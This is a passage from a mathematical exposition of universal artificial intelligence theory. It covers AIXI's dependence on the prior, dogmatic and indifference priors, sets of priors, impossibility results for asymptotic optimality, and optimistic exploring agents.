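$$\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\big(V^{\pi}_{\nu}-V^{\tilde\pi}_{\nu}\big)\ge 0.$$

Another agent may then do better in some environments, but its weighted gains cannot exceed its weighted losses. If it does worse only in one environment of weight 0.2, by 0.01, it can do better by at most 0.02 in an environment of weight 0.1. Splitting the sum into two, one for each agent, gives $V^\pi_\xi \ge V^{\tilde\pi}_\xi$, so the optimal agent must again have the highest value in the mixture.

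Bayes optimality, balanced Pareto optimality and maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence are therefore the same criterion, as Leike proved, except that Bayes optimality also covers histories the agent can never reach, while the other two concern value at the first step. Meeting all three gives AIXI no more support than meeting one.

### What the agent learns

Bayes-optimal agents do have guarantees that don't follow merely from the definition. One of them concerns prediction. If the true environment $\mu$ is in the class, then for any policy $\pi$,

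$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)\to 0$$

with probability 1 as $t$ grows, where $h_t$ is the history that $\pi$ itself has produced in $\mu$ by step $t$. The agent's estimate of how well its own policy will do thus becomes correct. This is on-policy convergence. Hutter had proved it for convergence in mean, and Leike strengthened it to convergence with probability 1.

The proof relies on the true environment $\mu$ having positive weight. The mixture gives every history at least $w(\mu)$ times its true probability, so anything that can happen under $\mu$ has positive probability under the mixture. By a classical theorem on merging opinions, the mixture's predictions then approach the true probabilities of all future events. This holds even if the environment is non-stationary or contains traps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies the positive-weight condition, known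 as a grain of truth, to agents whose surroundings include other learning agents.

However, the guarantee covers only the policy that the agent follows. In the example with the untested door, an agent with $q = 0.1$ keeps choosing the known door and correctly expects a reward of 0.6 at every step. If the untested door gives a reward of 1, the agent gets 0.4 less than it could at every step, even though its predictions are correct.

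### When the agent reaches optimal value

A further theorem gives conditions under which the Bayes-optimal agent does come to act as well as an informed agent. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that this happens whenever any policies at all could achieve it from the same histories. Suppose that for each step $t$ there is a policy $\tilde\pi_t$ to follow from then on, and that in every environment $\nu$ in the class,

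$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_t)-V^{\tilde\pi_t}_{\nu}(h_t)\to 0$$

with probability 1, where $V^*_\nu$ is the optimal value. Then the value of the Bayes-optimal policy also converges to the optimal value in the true environment. The condition has to hold for the actions that the Bayes-optimal agent actually takes. Those are hard to predict, so in practice one usually proves it for all sequences of actions.

The proof compares shortfalls from the optimal value. Writing $\pi^*_\xi$ for the Bayes-optimal policy and leaving out the history, we have

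$$w(\mu\mid h)\big(V^*_\mu-V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu\big)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\big(V^*_\nu-V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\nu\big)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\big(V^*_\nu-V^{\tilde\pi_t}_\nu\big).$$

The first inequality holds because the left side is one term of the first sum and no term is negative. The second holds because no policy has a smaller average shortfall than the Bayes-optimal one. The sum on the right tends to 0 by assumption, but the posterior weight of the true environment does not, because the ratio $\xi(h)/\mu(h)$ never rises in expectation and so converges to a finite limit. The shortfall in the true environment therefore tends to 0.

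By the same inequalities, if some policy's value at the first step is within $\Delta$ of optimal in every environment, the Bayes-optimal policy's is within $\Delta/w(\mu)$ of optimal in the true environment $\mu$. This bound is useful if $w(\mu)$ is one tenth, but not if it is about $2^{-1000}$, as it can be when the true environment takes a thousand bits to describe.

Hutter applied the theorem to ergodic Markov decision processes, in which at least one policy visits every state again and again. An agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps can act at random for about $m^{2/3}$ of them, estimate how the environment works, and then follow the best policy for its estimate. If $m$ is a million, it explores for 10,000 steps, or 1% of its life. Both the average reward lost by exploring and the error of the estimate shrink in proportion to $m^{-1/3}$. Since this method succeeds, the theorem implies that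 the Bayes-optimal policy does too.

For discounted rewards, the result requires an effective horizon that grows without limit, as it does when the weights fall as $1/k^2$. Geometric discounting does not meet this requirement, as the two-door example shows. Suppose an agent has always opened the door that pays 0.6. A policy that now tries the other door with probability $p$ falls at least $0.06p$ short of the optimal value if that door is worthless and at least $0.04(1-p)$ short if it pays 1. These shortfalls cannot both shrink to zero, however long the agent has waited. The theorem's condition therefore fails on the histories that an agent with $q = 0.1$ produces.

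With a growing horizon, a single trial uses up almost none of the remaining weight, but the theorem still fails for the class of all computable environments. In some of these environments, the untested door gives no reward until the agent has opened it many times in a row, and the required number grows as the agent gets older. If the number is a quarter of the agent's age and the weights fall as $1/k^2$, each such test uses up about a fifth of the remaining weight. The agent again cannot both make the test and avoid it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* lists the self-optimizing theorem among the results that do not apply to AIXI's class.

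### A prior that prevents exploration

An agent might have $q = 0.1$ only because of an unlucky choice of prior. Leike and Hutter showed how bad a prior can be by constructing a "dogmatic prior", which makes a Bayes-optimal agent follow almost any chosen policy.

Let $\pi$ be a computable policy, such as always opening the left door, and let the threshold be 0.1. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture, and let $\nu$ be an environment that responds exactly as $\xi$ would while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. This environment belongs to AIXI's class because a program for it only has to run $\pi$ and check the agent's actions against those of $\pi$.

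We can form a new mixture that gives $\nu$ ten times the weight of $\xi$. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are $10/11$ and $1/11$. Every environment in the class still has positive weight through $\xi$, so the result is a universal mixture.

While the agent follows $\pi$, both components give the same probability to everything it observes. No observation can favor one over the other, and the weight of $\nu$ stays at 0.909. If the agent deviates, it expects nothing with probability 0.909 and at most 1 with probability 0.091, so

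$$\text{value of deviating}\;\le\;0.909\times 0+0.091\times 1=0.091.$$

Continuing with $\pi$ has the same value under $\nu$ as under $\xi$. As long as this value is above 0.1, following $\pi$ is the only optimal choice. The agent therefore never deviates, which is the only way it could learn that the threat isn't real. Leike's later version of the proof assigns weights of 0.9 and 0.1 instead, which limits the value of deviating to 0.1.

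On-policy convergence does not solve this problem. If $\pi$ yields 0.3, the agent's estimate settles near 0.3, well above the threshold, so the agent keeps following $\pi$. In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep an agent on any arm whose expected reward is above zero. In a task that rewards correctly predicting each bit of a sequence, it can keep the agent on a policy that gets one bit in three right, when random guessing would get half.

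The construction works for Bayesian agents in general if the class contains the punishing environments and the designer can freely change the prior weights. Ergodic Markov decision processes with a growing horizon are an exception because they contain no permanent punishments. The self-optimizing theorem holds for these processes under every prior that gives each environment positive weight.

### Indifference and intelligence scores

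Another prior, the indifference prior, makes every policy Bayes-optimal. Suppose the agent cares only about its first $m$ steps and has two possible actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter defined the prior using a universal machine that reads $m$ extra bits at the start of each program and reverses the agent's action at every step where the corresponding bit is 1. A random program is as likely to reverse an action as to leave it alone. Averaged over all programs, every sequence of actions therefore leads to the same probabilities of observations and rewards, and AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

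The machine is contrived, since it has no program of $m$ bits or fewer and must be redesigned if the agent's lifetime increases. But it is universal, and AIXI's definition does not exclude it.

Leike added a third bad prior for AIXI*tl*, a computable variant of AIXI. AIXI*tl* searches for programs with a formal proof that they never overestimate their own value, and follows the one with the highest estimate. The bad prior uses a machine that also searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and would produce an impossible value if it found one. To verify any program, AIXI*tl* would have to prove that this search never succeeds. By Gödel's theorem, those axioms cannot prove this if they are consistent, so AIXI*tl* never verifies a program, however much time it has.

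Since the intelligence measure uses a prior too, the scores are just as easy to manipulate. Leike and Hutter derived several consequences:

- If we fix the measure and give AIXI a suitable dogmatic prior, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.
- If we fix AIXI and change the measure, AIXI can score at most 0.01 while the best agent scores at least 0.99. Such a measure puts weight 0.99 on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and every other first action leads to reward 1 forever.
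- For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some universal prior puts its score within 0.01 of the maximum.

Any positive number would work in place of 0.01. Saying that one agent is more intelligent than another in this sense therefore means nothing until someone specifies the machine.

Earlier work had treated the choice of machine as harmless. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter observed that changing the machine alters every complexity by at most a constant, so they picked one. That is a good reason in pure prediction. The number of errors Solomonoff's predictor makes on a computable sequence has a bound that depends on the sequence's complexity, so a different machine changes the bound only by a constant. The predictor sees each new bit regardless of its earlier guesses, so the data eventually correct a bad prior. But AIXI's data depend on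 its actions, so a bad prior can prevent the agent from collecting the evidence against that prior.

### Is dependence on the prior a defect?

A Bayesian can reply that the prior represents the agent's beliefs. Hutter had already suggested in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that the weights may be read as degrees of belief. On this reading, an agent that is 91% sure that disobedience means permanent ruin is right to obey. It would be odd for a theory of rational choice to imply otherwise, since the fault is in the agent's belief.

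This is a good defense of Bayes optimality as a standard of consistency between beliefs and actions, but it does not support the stronger claim that AIXI is unbiased or free of parameters, which was the attraction of a universal prior. The complete class theorem also left the choice of prior open. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on the universal Turing machine used to define the prior.

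One could try to remove the arbitrariness by finding a natural machine. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* illustrates how much the choice of machine matters with a string of a million random bits. An ordinary machine running a random program produces this string with probability about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Another machine prints the string whenever the program is a single 0, and works normally after reading an initial 1. It produces the string with probability above one half.

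The second machine can imitate the first after reading one extra bit, while the first must read the whole string to imitate the second. Müller therefore proposed that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. He imagined a random walk that moves from each universal machine to the machines it imitates when it reads a random bit. If the long-run share of time spent at each machine converged, those shares would be natural weights.

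Müller proved that no such stationary distribution exists for the set of all machines. There is an endless chain of machines in which each imitates the next with a probability that rapidly approaches 1, so the walk may move down the chain and never return. Some restricted sets of machines do have stationary distributions, but relabeling the outputs of such a set produces another that is equally good. He argued that this ambiguity would make any other attempt fail too, but his argument relies on symmetry and does not prove the claim for every possible definition of naturalness.

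A more modest proposal is to require that the chosen machine and some reference machine can each imitate the other with a short program. This excludes the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because imitation in one direction takes $m$ bits. It is much less effective against dogmatic priors. At a threshold of 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs only 4 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, and the number of bits needed in the other direction depends mainly on how complicated $\pi$ is, which is very little for a policy like "do nothing". The proposal also leaves open which reference machine to use.

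A designer could instead give the agent a protected learning phase before it acts alone, in which a teacher chooses some of its actions and shields it from lasting harm. This can overcome the dogmatic prior described above. If the teacher makes the agent deviate from $\pi$ once and a positive reward follows, that reward rules out the punishing environment. The environment's weight falls to 0, and the agent plans with the ordinary mixture from then on.

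But the class also contains an environment that punishes only deviations after step 1,000. If the protected phase lasts 1,000 steps, the agent cannot use anything that happens during it to distinguish this environment from the ordinary mixture, and by the same calculation the value of deviating is again at most 0.091. A learning phase therefore protects against some bad priors but not all. It also requires a teacher who already knows which actions are dangerous.

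### Sets of priors

An agent that is unsure which prior to use could keep several. It would calculate each policy's expected value under every prior in the set, then choose the policy whose lowest expected value is highest. If the set contains only one prior, this is Bayes optimality. If it contains every possible prior, this is the same as maximizing the worst-case value, because for each policy some prior puts all its weight on the environment where that policy does worst.

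Between these extremes the rule can differ from both. Suppose an agent must choose once among three doors and then receives the same reward at every step:

| Door | Reward in A | Reward in B | Expected value, weight of A is 0.7 | Lowest expected value, weight of A from 0.5 to 0.9 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
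| Safe | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The Bayes-optimal agent picks the bold door, the worst-case agent picks the safe one, and the agent with a set of priors picks the middle one.

In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that a person whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if by this rule. Kosoy's theory of infra-Bayesianism extends the idea to agents that learn. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the environment and leave the rest open. The theory is meant for environments too complicated to be in the agent's class, where the guarantees for Bayesian mixtures no longer apply.

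AIXI already follows a rule of this kind. Some programs in its class stop producing output, and no algorithm can filter them all out in advance, so the mixture's probabilities for the next observation can sum to less than 1. The missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the agent dies. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proposes treating it as ignorance about what happens next. The mixture then represents the set of all distributions obtained by dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations.

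If the smallest possible reward is 0, the lowest expected value over this set equals AIXI's usual value, because the worst continuation is then an endless run of zero rewards, which has the same value as death.

If the smallest reward is positive, the best action can depend on which interpretation is used. In an example adapted from Wyeth and Hutter, a cautious action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives a reward of 1, but each time the agent takes it there is a one-half chance that the prediction breaks off before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always acting cautiously is worth 0.5. If the break means death, always taking the risk is worth $1/4+1/16+\dots = 1/3$, so caution is better. If it means ignorance and every reward is at least 0.5, always taking the risk is worth at least $2/3$, which is more than caution is worth.

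Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. Assuming the worst also does not protect the agent from dogmatic priors. Suppose the set of priors consists of the ordinary mixture and the dogmatic one with a threshold of 0.1. Following $\pi$ has the same value under both, while deviating at the first step is worth at most 0.091 under the dogmatic one. The agent therefore starts by following $\pi$ whenever that policy is worth more than 0.1, however well deviating would do under the ordinary mixture. If the set contains every prior over all computable environments, the lowest expected value of every policy is 0, because some of those environments never give any reward, so the rule cannot distinguish between policies.

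## Optimality in the long run: definitions and impossibility results

Over the class of all computable environments, Pareto optimality and worst-case value do not distinguish between policies, and Bayes optimality depends on the prior. Another approach lets the agent do badly while it learns but requires it to eventually act well in every environment in the class. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this requirement and proves that agents often cannot meet it.

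### The gap from the agent's own history

Let $h_t$ be the history that a policy $\pi$ has produced in the true environment $\mu$ before step $t$. The gap at step $t$ is the difference between the optimal value and the policy's own value from that history:

$$g_t = V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t).$$

The policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class $\mathcal{M}$ if, for every $\mu$ in $\mathcal{M}$,

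$$g_t\to 0 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, for every $\mu$ in $\mathcal{M}$, the average gap vanishes:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} g_t\to 0 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

Both definitions compare the agent with an informed policy that takes over at $h_t$, so every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the original two-door problem.

The gap has to vanish only on histories that the agent produces. Lattimore and Hutter contrast this with the stricter self-optimizing property, which requires the gap to vanish along every infinite history. Suppose an agent can change doors, and it tries each one once and then keeps to the better one. Its gap vanishes on its own histories. But if someone else had always opened the left door for it, the agent would not know the right door's reward, and its gap need not vanish.

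### How the variants relate

A policy that chooses at random may have a different gap each time it runs, so there are two further ways for the gap to vanish. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, define asymptotic optimality in mean, which requires $\mathbb{E}[g_t]\to 0$, and asymptotic optimality in probability, which requires the probability that $g_t$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ to tend to 0 for every positive $\varepsilon$. These two are equivalent because the gap always lies between 0 and 1:

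$$\varepsilon\,P(g_t>\varepsilon)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[g_t]\;\le\;\varepsilon+P(g_t>\varepsilon).$$

The first inequality shows that a vanishing mean makes large gaps improbable, and the second shows the converse.

Strong optimality implies all the other variants. A weakly optimal policy may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time it spends on them goes to zero. Lattimore and Hutter believe that an agent needs this freedom to learn its environment. They considered requiring the number of serious errors to grow more slowly than $\log n$, but chose the weakest condition of this form that still seemed meaningful.

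An example from Leike and colleagues shows that a policy can be weakly optimal without being strongly optimal. One arm of a bandit pays 1, the other pays 0, and the policy pulls the second arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. With $\gamma=0.9$, the next reward carries a tenth of the weight, so the gap between the optimal value and the policy's value is at least 0.1 at each of those steps. The gap therefore does not converge to zero.

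The average gap does go to zero. Each bad pull adds 0.1 to the gap at its own step, 0.09 to the gap one step earlier, 0.081 to the gap before that, and so on, for a total of at most 1. The first thousand steps contain ten bad pulls, and the average gap over them is about 0.007. The first million steps contain twenty, and the average is about 0.00002. Since nothing here is random, the expected gap equals the gap itself, so the policy is not optimal in mean either.

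Optimality in mean also does not imply weak optimality, so the two are incomparable. Suppose an agent divides time into blocks, with block $n$ running from step $2^n$ to step $2^{n+1}-1$. Independently for each block, it pulls the worthless arm throughout with probability $1/n$ and the best arm otherwise. The probability of being in a bad block tends to 0, so the policy is optimal in mean. But the sum of $1/n$ is infinite and the choices are independent, so with probability 1 there are infinitely many bad blocks. Each block makes up about half of the time elapsed by its end, so the average gap keeps returning to about one half, and the policy is not weakly optimal.

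### No deterministic policy is strongly optimal

Lattimore and Hutter proved their impossibility results for the class of all deterministic computable environments, in which a program determines every observation and reward exactly. The results also hold for any larger class, including AIXI's, because a policy for a larger class must succeed in all of these environments and others.

The argument begins with an environment $\mu$ that has two actions, up and down. Up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0, so the optimal policy always goes up and has value 1/2. Suppose some deterministic policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal.

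A long run is an unbroken series of downs just long enough to carry more than a quarter of the discount weight remaining when it starts. This takes 3 steps at $\gamma=0.9$ and 29 at $\gamma=0.99$. When $\pi$ is about to make a long run, its value in $\mu$ is at most three quarters of 1/2, or 3/8, so the gap is at least 1/8. Strong optimality permits a gap of that size only finitely often, so after some step $T$, $\pi$ never makes another long run.

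A second environment, $\nu$, behaves exactly like $\mu$ unless the agent completes a long run that begins at step $T$ or later. From the last step of that run onwards, down gives a reward of 1. Since $\pi$ never completes such a run, it takes the same actions and receives the same rewards in $\nu$ as in $\mu$, and its value is never above 1/2.

An informed agent could go down at every step from any step $t\ge T$. It would receive nothing for the first part of the run, which carries at most a quarter of the weight, and then 1 at every step. Its value would be at least 3/4, and so

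$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_t)\;\ge\;\tfrac34-\tfrac12=\tfrac14\quad\text{for every } t\ge T.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$, for instance, the informed agent gives up two rewards and then receives 1 forever, which is worth 0.81.

The gap in $\nu$ is permanent because an agent that is strongly optimal in $\mu$ must eventually stop making long runs, and then it cannot discover that it is in $\nu$. The environment $\nu$ belongs to the class even when $\pi$ is not computable, because a program for $\nu$ needs only the number $T$ and the discount weights. The proof does require computable discount weights. Lattimore and Hutter thought it likely that some non-computable weights would allow strong optimality, but they expected these to be unrealistic.

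Leike concludes more generally from such constructions that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often, each time for an entire effective horizon. If it last explores at step 10,000, it cannot distinguish an environment that never changes from one where a better option opens at step 10,001. If it always explores too briefly, it never reaches rewards that require longer exploration.

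Weak optimality allows such tests. At $\gamma=0.9$, for example, an agent could go down three times in a row starting at steps 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on. These tests take up a vanishing fraction of its time in $\mu$, but one of them will unlock the reward in $\nu$, however large $T$ is. Lattimore and Hutter showed that, under geometric discounting, some policy is weakly optimal in every deterministic computable environment.

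### No computable policy is even weakly optimal

However, no program can carry out such a policy. Let $\pi$ be any computable deterministic policy, and consider an environment that gives reward 1 for every action except the one $\pi$ would take after the current history, for which it gives reward 0. This environment is computable, because a program for it only has to run $\pi$. At every step the policy receives 0 and an informed agent receives 1, so the average gap between their rewards is always 1.

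Suppose, for example, that $\pi$ opens the left door first, repeats its choice after a reward of 1, and switches doors after a reward of 0. In the environment built against it, $\pi$ opens the left door, then the right, and keeps alternating, getting a reward of 0 every time. An informed agent opens the right door first and gets a reward of 1. Since $\pi$ would now repeat that choice, the next reward is behind the left door, and the informed agent gets a reward of 1 at every step by alternating doors.

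This argument does not apply to a non-computable policy, because the environment built against it would also be non-computable and so fall outside the class.

Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a computable policy with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal, though they thought it unlikely. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, note that a simple modification of the argument rules out strong optimality for such policies. One possible modification uses an environment that estimates the policy's probabilities for two actions to within 0.01 and gives a reward of 1 only for the action with the lower estimate. The policy takes that action with probability at most 0.51, so its value is at most 0.51, while an informed agent has value 1. The gap is always at least 0.49, which also rules out weak optimality and optimality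 in mean.

How much this matters depends on how plausible such environments are. Lattimore and Hutter point out that the counterexample is about as complex as the policy it defeats and is built only to defeat it, whereas the world in general does not appear to be adversarial. An environment that contains another learning agent may be an exception, because each agent could keep growing more complex in response to the other. They also observe that, for some large classes, their weakly optimal policy can be computed given a source of random numbers. This holds when a program can list all the environments in the class and each of them is computable. One such class consists of the Markov decision processes with finitely many states, deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

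### When the horizon grows with the agent's age

Under geometric discounting, a test at step 1,000,000 takes no longer than a test at step 10. If the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, so does the length of the tests, and no deterministic policy can be even weakly optimal.

Lattimore and Hutter proved this for the discount weights

$$\gamma_k=\frac{1}{k(k+1)}=\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}.$$

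The terms cancel in the sum, so the weight remaining at step $t$ is $\Gamma_t=1/t$. Half of this weight, $1/t-1/(2t)=1/(2t)$, falls on steps $t$ to $2t-1$. An agent at step 1,000 therefore has half its remaining weight on the next 1,000 steps, and an agent at step 1,000,000 has half on the next million.

Let up pay 1/2 and down pay 1/4 in an environment $\mu$. A full-length run now means going down at every step from some step $t$ to step $2t-1$. At step $s$ of such a run, the remaining downs carry a fraction $1-s/(2t)$ of the weight and each loses 1/4, so the gap is at least

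$$\tfrac14\Big(1-\frac{s}{2t}\Big).$$

The gap is at least 1/8 at the start of the run, and this lower bound declines steadily as the run continues, so the total gap over the run is at least $(t+1)/16$. Since the run ends at step $2t-1$, the average gap since the agent's first step is more than 1/32. This is true however late the run begins, because a run's length is proportional to its starting step. A weakly optimal policy can therefore make only finitely many full-length runs.

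The rest of the proof resembles the earlier one. Let $T$ be a step after which the policy starts no more full-length runs, and let $\nu$ be an environment in which completing such a run after step $T$ raises the reward for down to 1 from then on. From any later step, going down forever earns 1/4 on the first half of the weight and 1 on the second half, so its value is 5/8. The policy never unlocks the higher reward and has value at most 1/2. Its gap is therefore at least 1/8 at every later step, and its average gap cannot tend to zero. The policy fails in $\nu$ because it stopped making full-length runs, which it had to do to succeed in $\mu$.

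The effective horizon can also grow more slowly than the agent's age. With weights $e^{-\sqrt{k}}/\sqrt{k}$, 99% of the remaining weight falls on roughly the next 940 steps at step 10,000, and on roughly the next 9,200 steps at step 1,000,000. A test lasting one effective horizon therefore shrinks from about 9% of the agent's age to about 0.9%. According to Leike, who draws on later work by Lattimore, weak optimality is possible if this fraction tends to zero, but otherwise no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in all computable environments.

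Lattimore and Hutter report that all their impossibility results still hold if discounting is replaced with a limit on total reward, as in Legg and Hutter's original intelligence measure. They also report that the existence of a weakly optimal policy does not hold in that setting.

### What random choices change

The comparison of optimality notions in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) lists strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, citing the 2011 theorem. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues presented an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including those that respond at random. The results are consistent because the 2015 paper defines a policy as a function that gives a single action after each history, whereas the 2019 agent chooses some of its actions at random. Leike and colleagues had noted in 2016 that the question was still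 open for random policies.

The up/down problem shows the effect of adding randomness. Let $\gamma=0.9$, so that three downs in a row unlock the hidden reward. At each step $t$, the agent takes the action that has given the best reward so far, except that with probability $t^{-1/3}$ it takes the other one. In $\mu$, where down never gives a reward, taking down loses 1/2, so the gap at step $t$ is at most $t^{-1/3}/2$. This bound is 0.05 at step 1,000 and 0.005 at step 1,000,000, and the gap tends to zero.

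With probability 1, the agent still makes infinitely many runs of three downs in a row in $\mu$, because the probability of such a run starting at step $t$ is about $(t^{-1/3})^3=1/t$, and the sum of $1/t$ over all steps is infinite. In $\nu$ it eventually completes one after step $T$, however large $T$ is. From then on it normally goes down and only occasionally goes up, so its gap tends to zero in $\nu$ too.

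The probability of exploring must not fall too fast. Cohen and colleagues give $1/t$ as an example of a probability that tends to zero while the agent still explores infinitely often. But the probability of exploring three times in a row would then be about $1/t^3$, which has a finite sum, so the agent would make only finitely many runs of three or more exploratory steps. A probability of $1/\ln t$ falls slowly enough to produce infinitely many runs of every fixed length.

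A deterministic policy cannot do the same, because a policy's value is an expectation over the agent's own future choices. If a deterministic policy is about to go down, its value includes the certain loss, whereas a random policy's value includes only a small chance of that loss. If the agent tossed all its coins in advance and followed the recorded results, it would receive the same rewards, but its policy would be deterministic, and its gap in $\mu$ would be at least 0.05 whenever the next recorded result meant going down. A strongly optimal random agent may therefore make infinitely many moves that lose reward, as long as the probability of making one soon tends to zero.

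For the same reason, the agent must not commit to a whole test. Suppose it starts a test with probability $1/t$ and then always completes the three downs. After the first down, two more are certain, and the gap in $\mu$ is at least 0.095. This happens infinitely often, so the policy is not strongly optimal, although it is optimal in mean. Leike and colleagues used a similar example to show that Thompson sampling, a random policy they had proved optimal in mean, is not strongly optimal. The agent of Cohen and colleagues decides again at every step whether to continue a test.

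### Horizons that grow without bound

The 2019 result requires a bounded horizon. For any fraction, such as 1%, there must be a fixed number of steps that carries all but that fraction of the remaining weight, however old the agent is. Geometric discounting meets this condition, but the weights $1/(k(k+1))$ and $e^{-\sqrt{k}}/\sqrt{k}$ do not. For the class of all computable environments, the answers known so far depend on the horizon as follows:

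| Effective horizon | Strong, deterministic policy | Weak, deterministic policy | Strong, random policy | In mean, random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Impossible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Grows without bound, but becomes a vanishing fraction of the agent's age | Impossible | Possible | Unknown | Possible |
| Grows in proportion to the agent's age | Impossible | Impossible | Unknown | Possible |

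The entries for optimality in mean rest on Thompson sampling, which achieves it under any discounting. The up/down problem with weights $1/(k(k+1))$ shows how this is possible where no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. Consider an agent that makes a full-length run with probability $1/n$ at each step $2^n$. Its expected gap tends to zero, yet with probability 1 it makes infinitely many full-length runs and so finds any hidden reward. It still isn't weakly optimal, because each of these runs raises its average gap above 1/32.

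It is an open question whether a random policy can be strongly optimal with an unbounded horizon. Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that the answer is no. Their proof shows that, for any fixed number of steps $k$, the agent's predictions about the next $k$ steps eventually become accurate, whatever it might do in those steps. An agent with a growing horizon needs accurate predictions over more and more steps, which the proof does not guarantee. For example, if the prediction error over the next $k$ steps were $k/(k+t)$ at step $t$, it would tend to zero for every fixed $k$, but an agent whose horizon at step $t$ is $t$ steps would always face an error of one half. The impossibility proof for horizons that grow in proportion to the agent's age does not settle the question either, because, as Leike emphasizes, it covers only deterministic policies.

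## Agents built to be optimal in the long run

A Bayes-optimal agent may never try an untested door that gives a reward of either 1 or 0 if it knows that another door gives 0.6 and it assigns the reward of 1 a probability of only 0.1. To be optimal in the long run, an agent needs a reason to explore other than expected reward. The known constructions provide different reasons, and how an agent explores largely determines which variant of asymptotic optimality it achieves.

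### Optimistic agents

An optimistic agent plans for the most favorable environment that its observations still allow. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, define such an agent for any finite class of deterministic environments:

1. Among the environments consistent with the history, choose the one with the highest optimal value.
2. Follow the optimal policy for that environment as long as its predictions are correct.
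3. When a prediction fails, discard every environment that the history contradicts and return to step 1.

In the example with the untested door, this agent tries the door at once because a reward of 1 is more than 0.6, however small the prior weight of the better possibility. If the door gives no reward, the agent discards the environment in which it does and stays with the known door from then on.

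From some step onwards, the agent's value is exactly the optimal value. Each failed prediction removes at least one environment, so only finitely many predictions can fail. After the last failure, the agent receives exactly the rewards that its chosen environment $\nu^*$ predicts, so its value in the true environment $\mu$ is

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h)=V^*_{\nu^*}(h)\ge V^*_{\mu}(h).$$

The inequality holds because the agent never discards the true environment and always chooses the candidate with the highest optimal value. The agent may therefore hold a false belief about its environment forever, but only if that belief does not reduce the value it achieves.

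The proof also limits how long the agent can do badly. Its gap can exceed $\varepsilon$ only if a prediction is about to fail within the effective horizon, which gives at most

$$|\mathcal{M}|\,\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}$$

such steps, where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of environments. With 100 environments, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is about 4,600 steps. Few results for such general environments give a number at all, but this one grows in proportion to the number of environments. A class that describes 30 independent yes-or-no facts already has about a billion members.

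If environments respond at random, a single observation may not rule any of them out. The agent therefore discards an environment when the probability that environment gives the history falls below a fraction $z$ of the highest probability that any environment in the class gives it. The agent chooses its favorite afresh at every step.

This rule can discard the true environment by bad luck. For each false environment, there is a probability of at most $z$ that it ever makes the history $1/z$ times as probable as the true environment does. With 100 environments and $z = 0.0001$, the probability of ever discarding the true environment is therefore at most 0.01. If the true environment is never discarded, the agent's gap tends to zero, because the remaining environments' predictions about the results of the agent's own policy converge to the true environment's predictions. Lowering $z$ can make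 the probability of failure as small as the designer wants, but the agent then needs more evidence to discard a false environment.

Sunehag and Hutter extend the method to some infinite classes, such as all Markov decision processes with a given number of states. Every member of such a class is close to one of finitely many representatives, so an agent that considers only the representatives can come within any chosen tolerance of the optimal value.

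The class of all computable environments has no such set of representatives, and optimism can fail completely there. In the up/down problem with $\gamma = 0.9$, up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives nothing, but three downs in a row might unlock a reward of 1 at every step. Suppose that for every $T$, the class contains an environment where this works only for runs that begin at step $T$ or later. The optimistic agent goes down three times, receives nothing and rules out the environments where $T$ is no later than the step where it started. But in an environment where $T$ is one step later, the agent has already made two of the three required downs, so it goes down again. This repeats at every later step, so if down never gives a reward, the agent never receives one.

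### BayesExp and the value of information

Lattimore and Hutter used another method in 2011 to build a weakly optimal agent for the class of all deterministic computable environments. The agent keeps a list of environments and acts optimally for the first one consistent with its observations. It occasionally interrupts this behavior with a burst of random actions. These bursts eventually uncover any hidden reward, but they don't depend on what the agent still has to learn.

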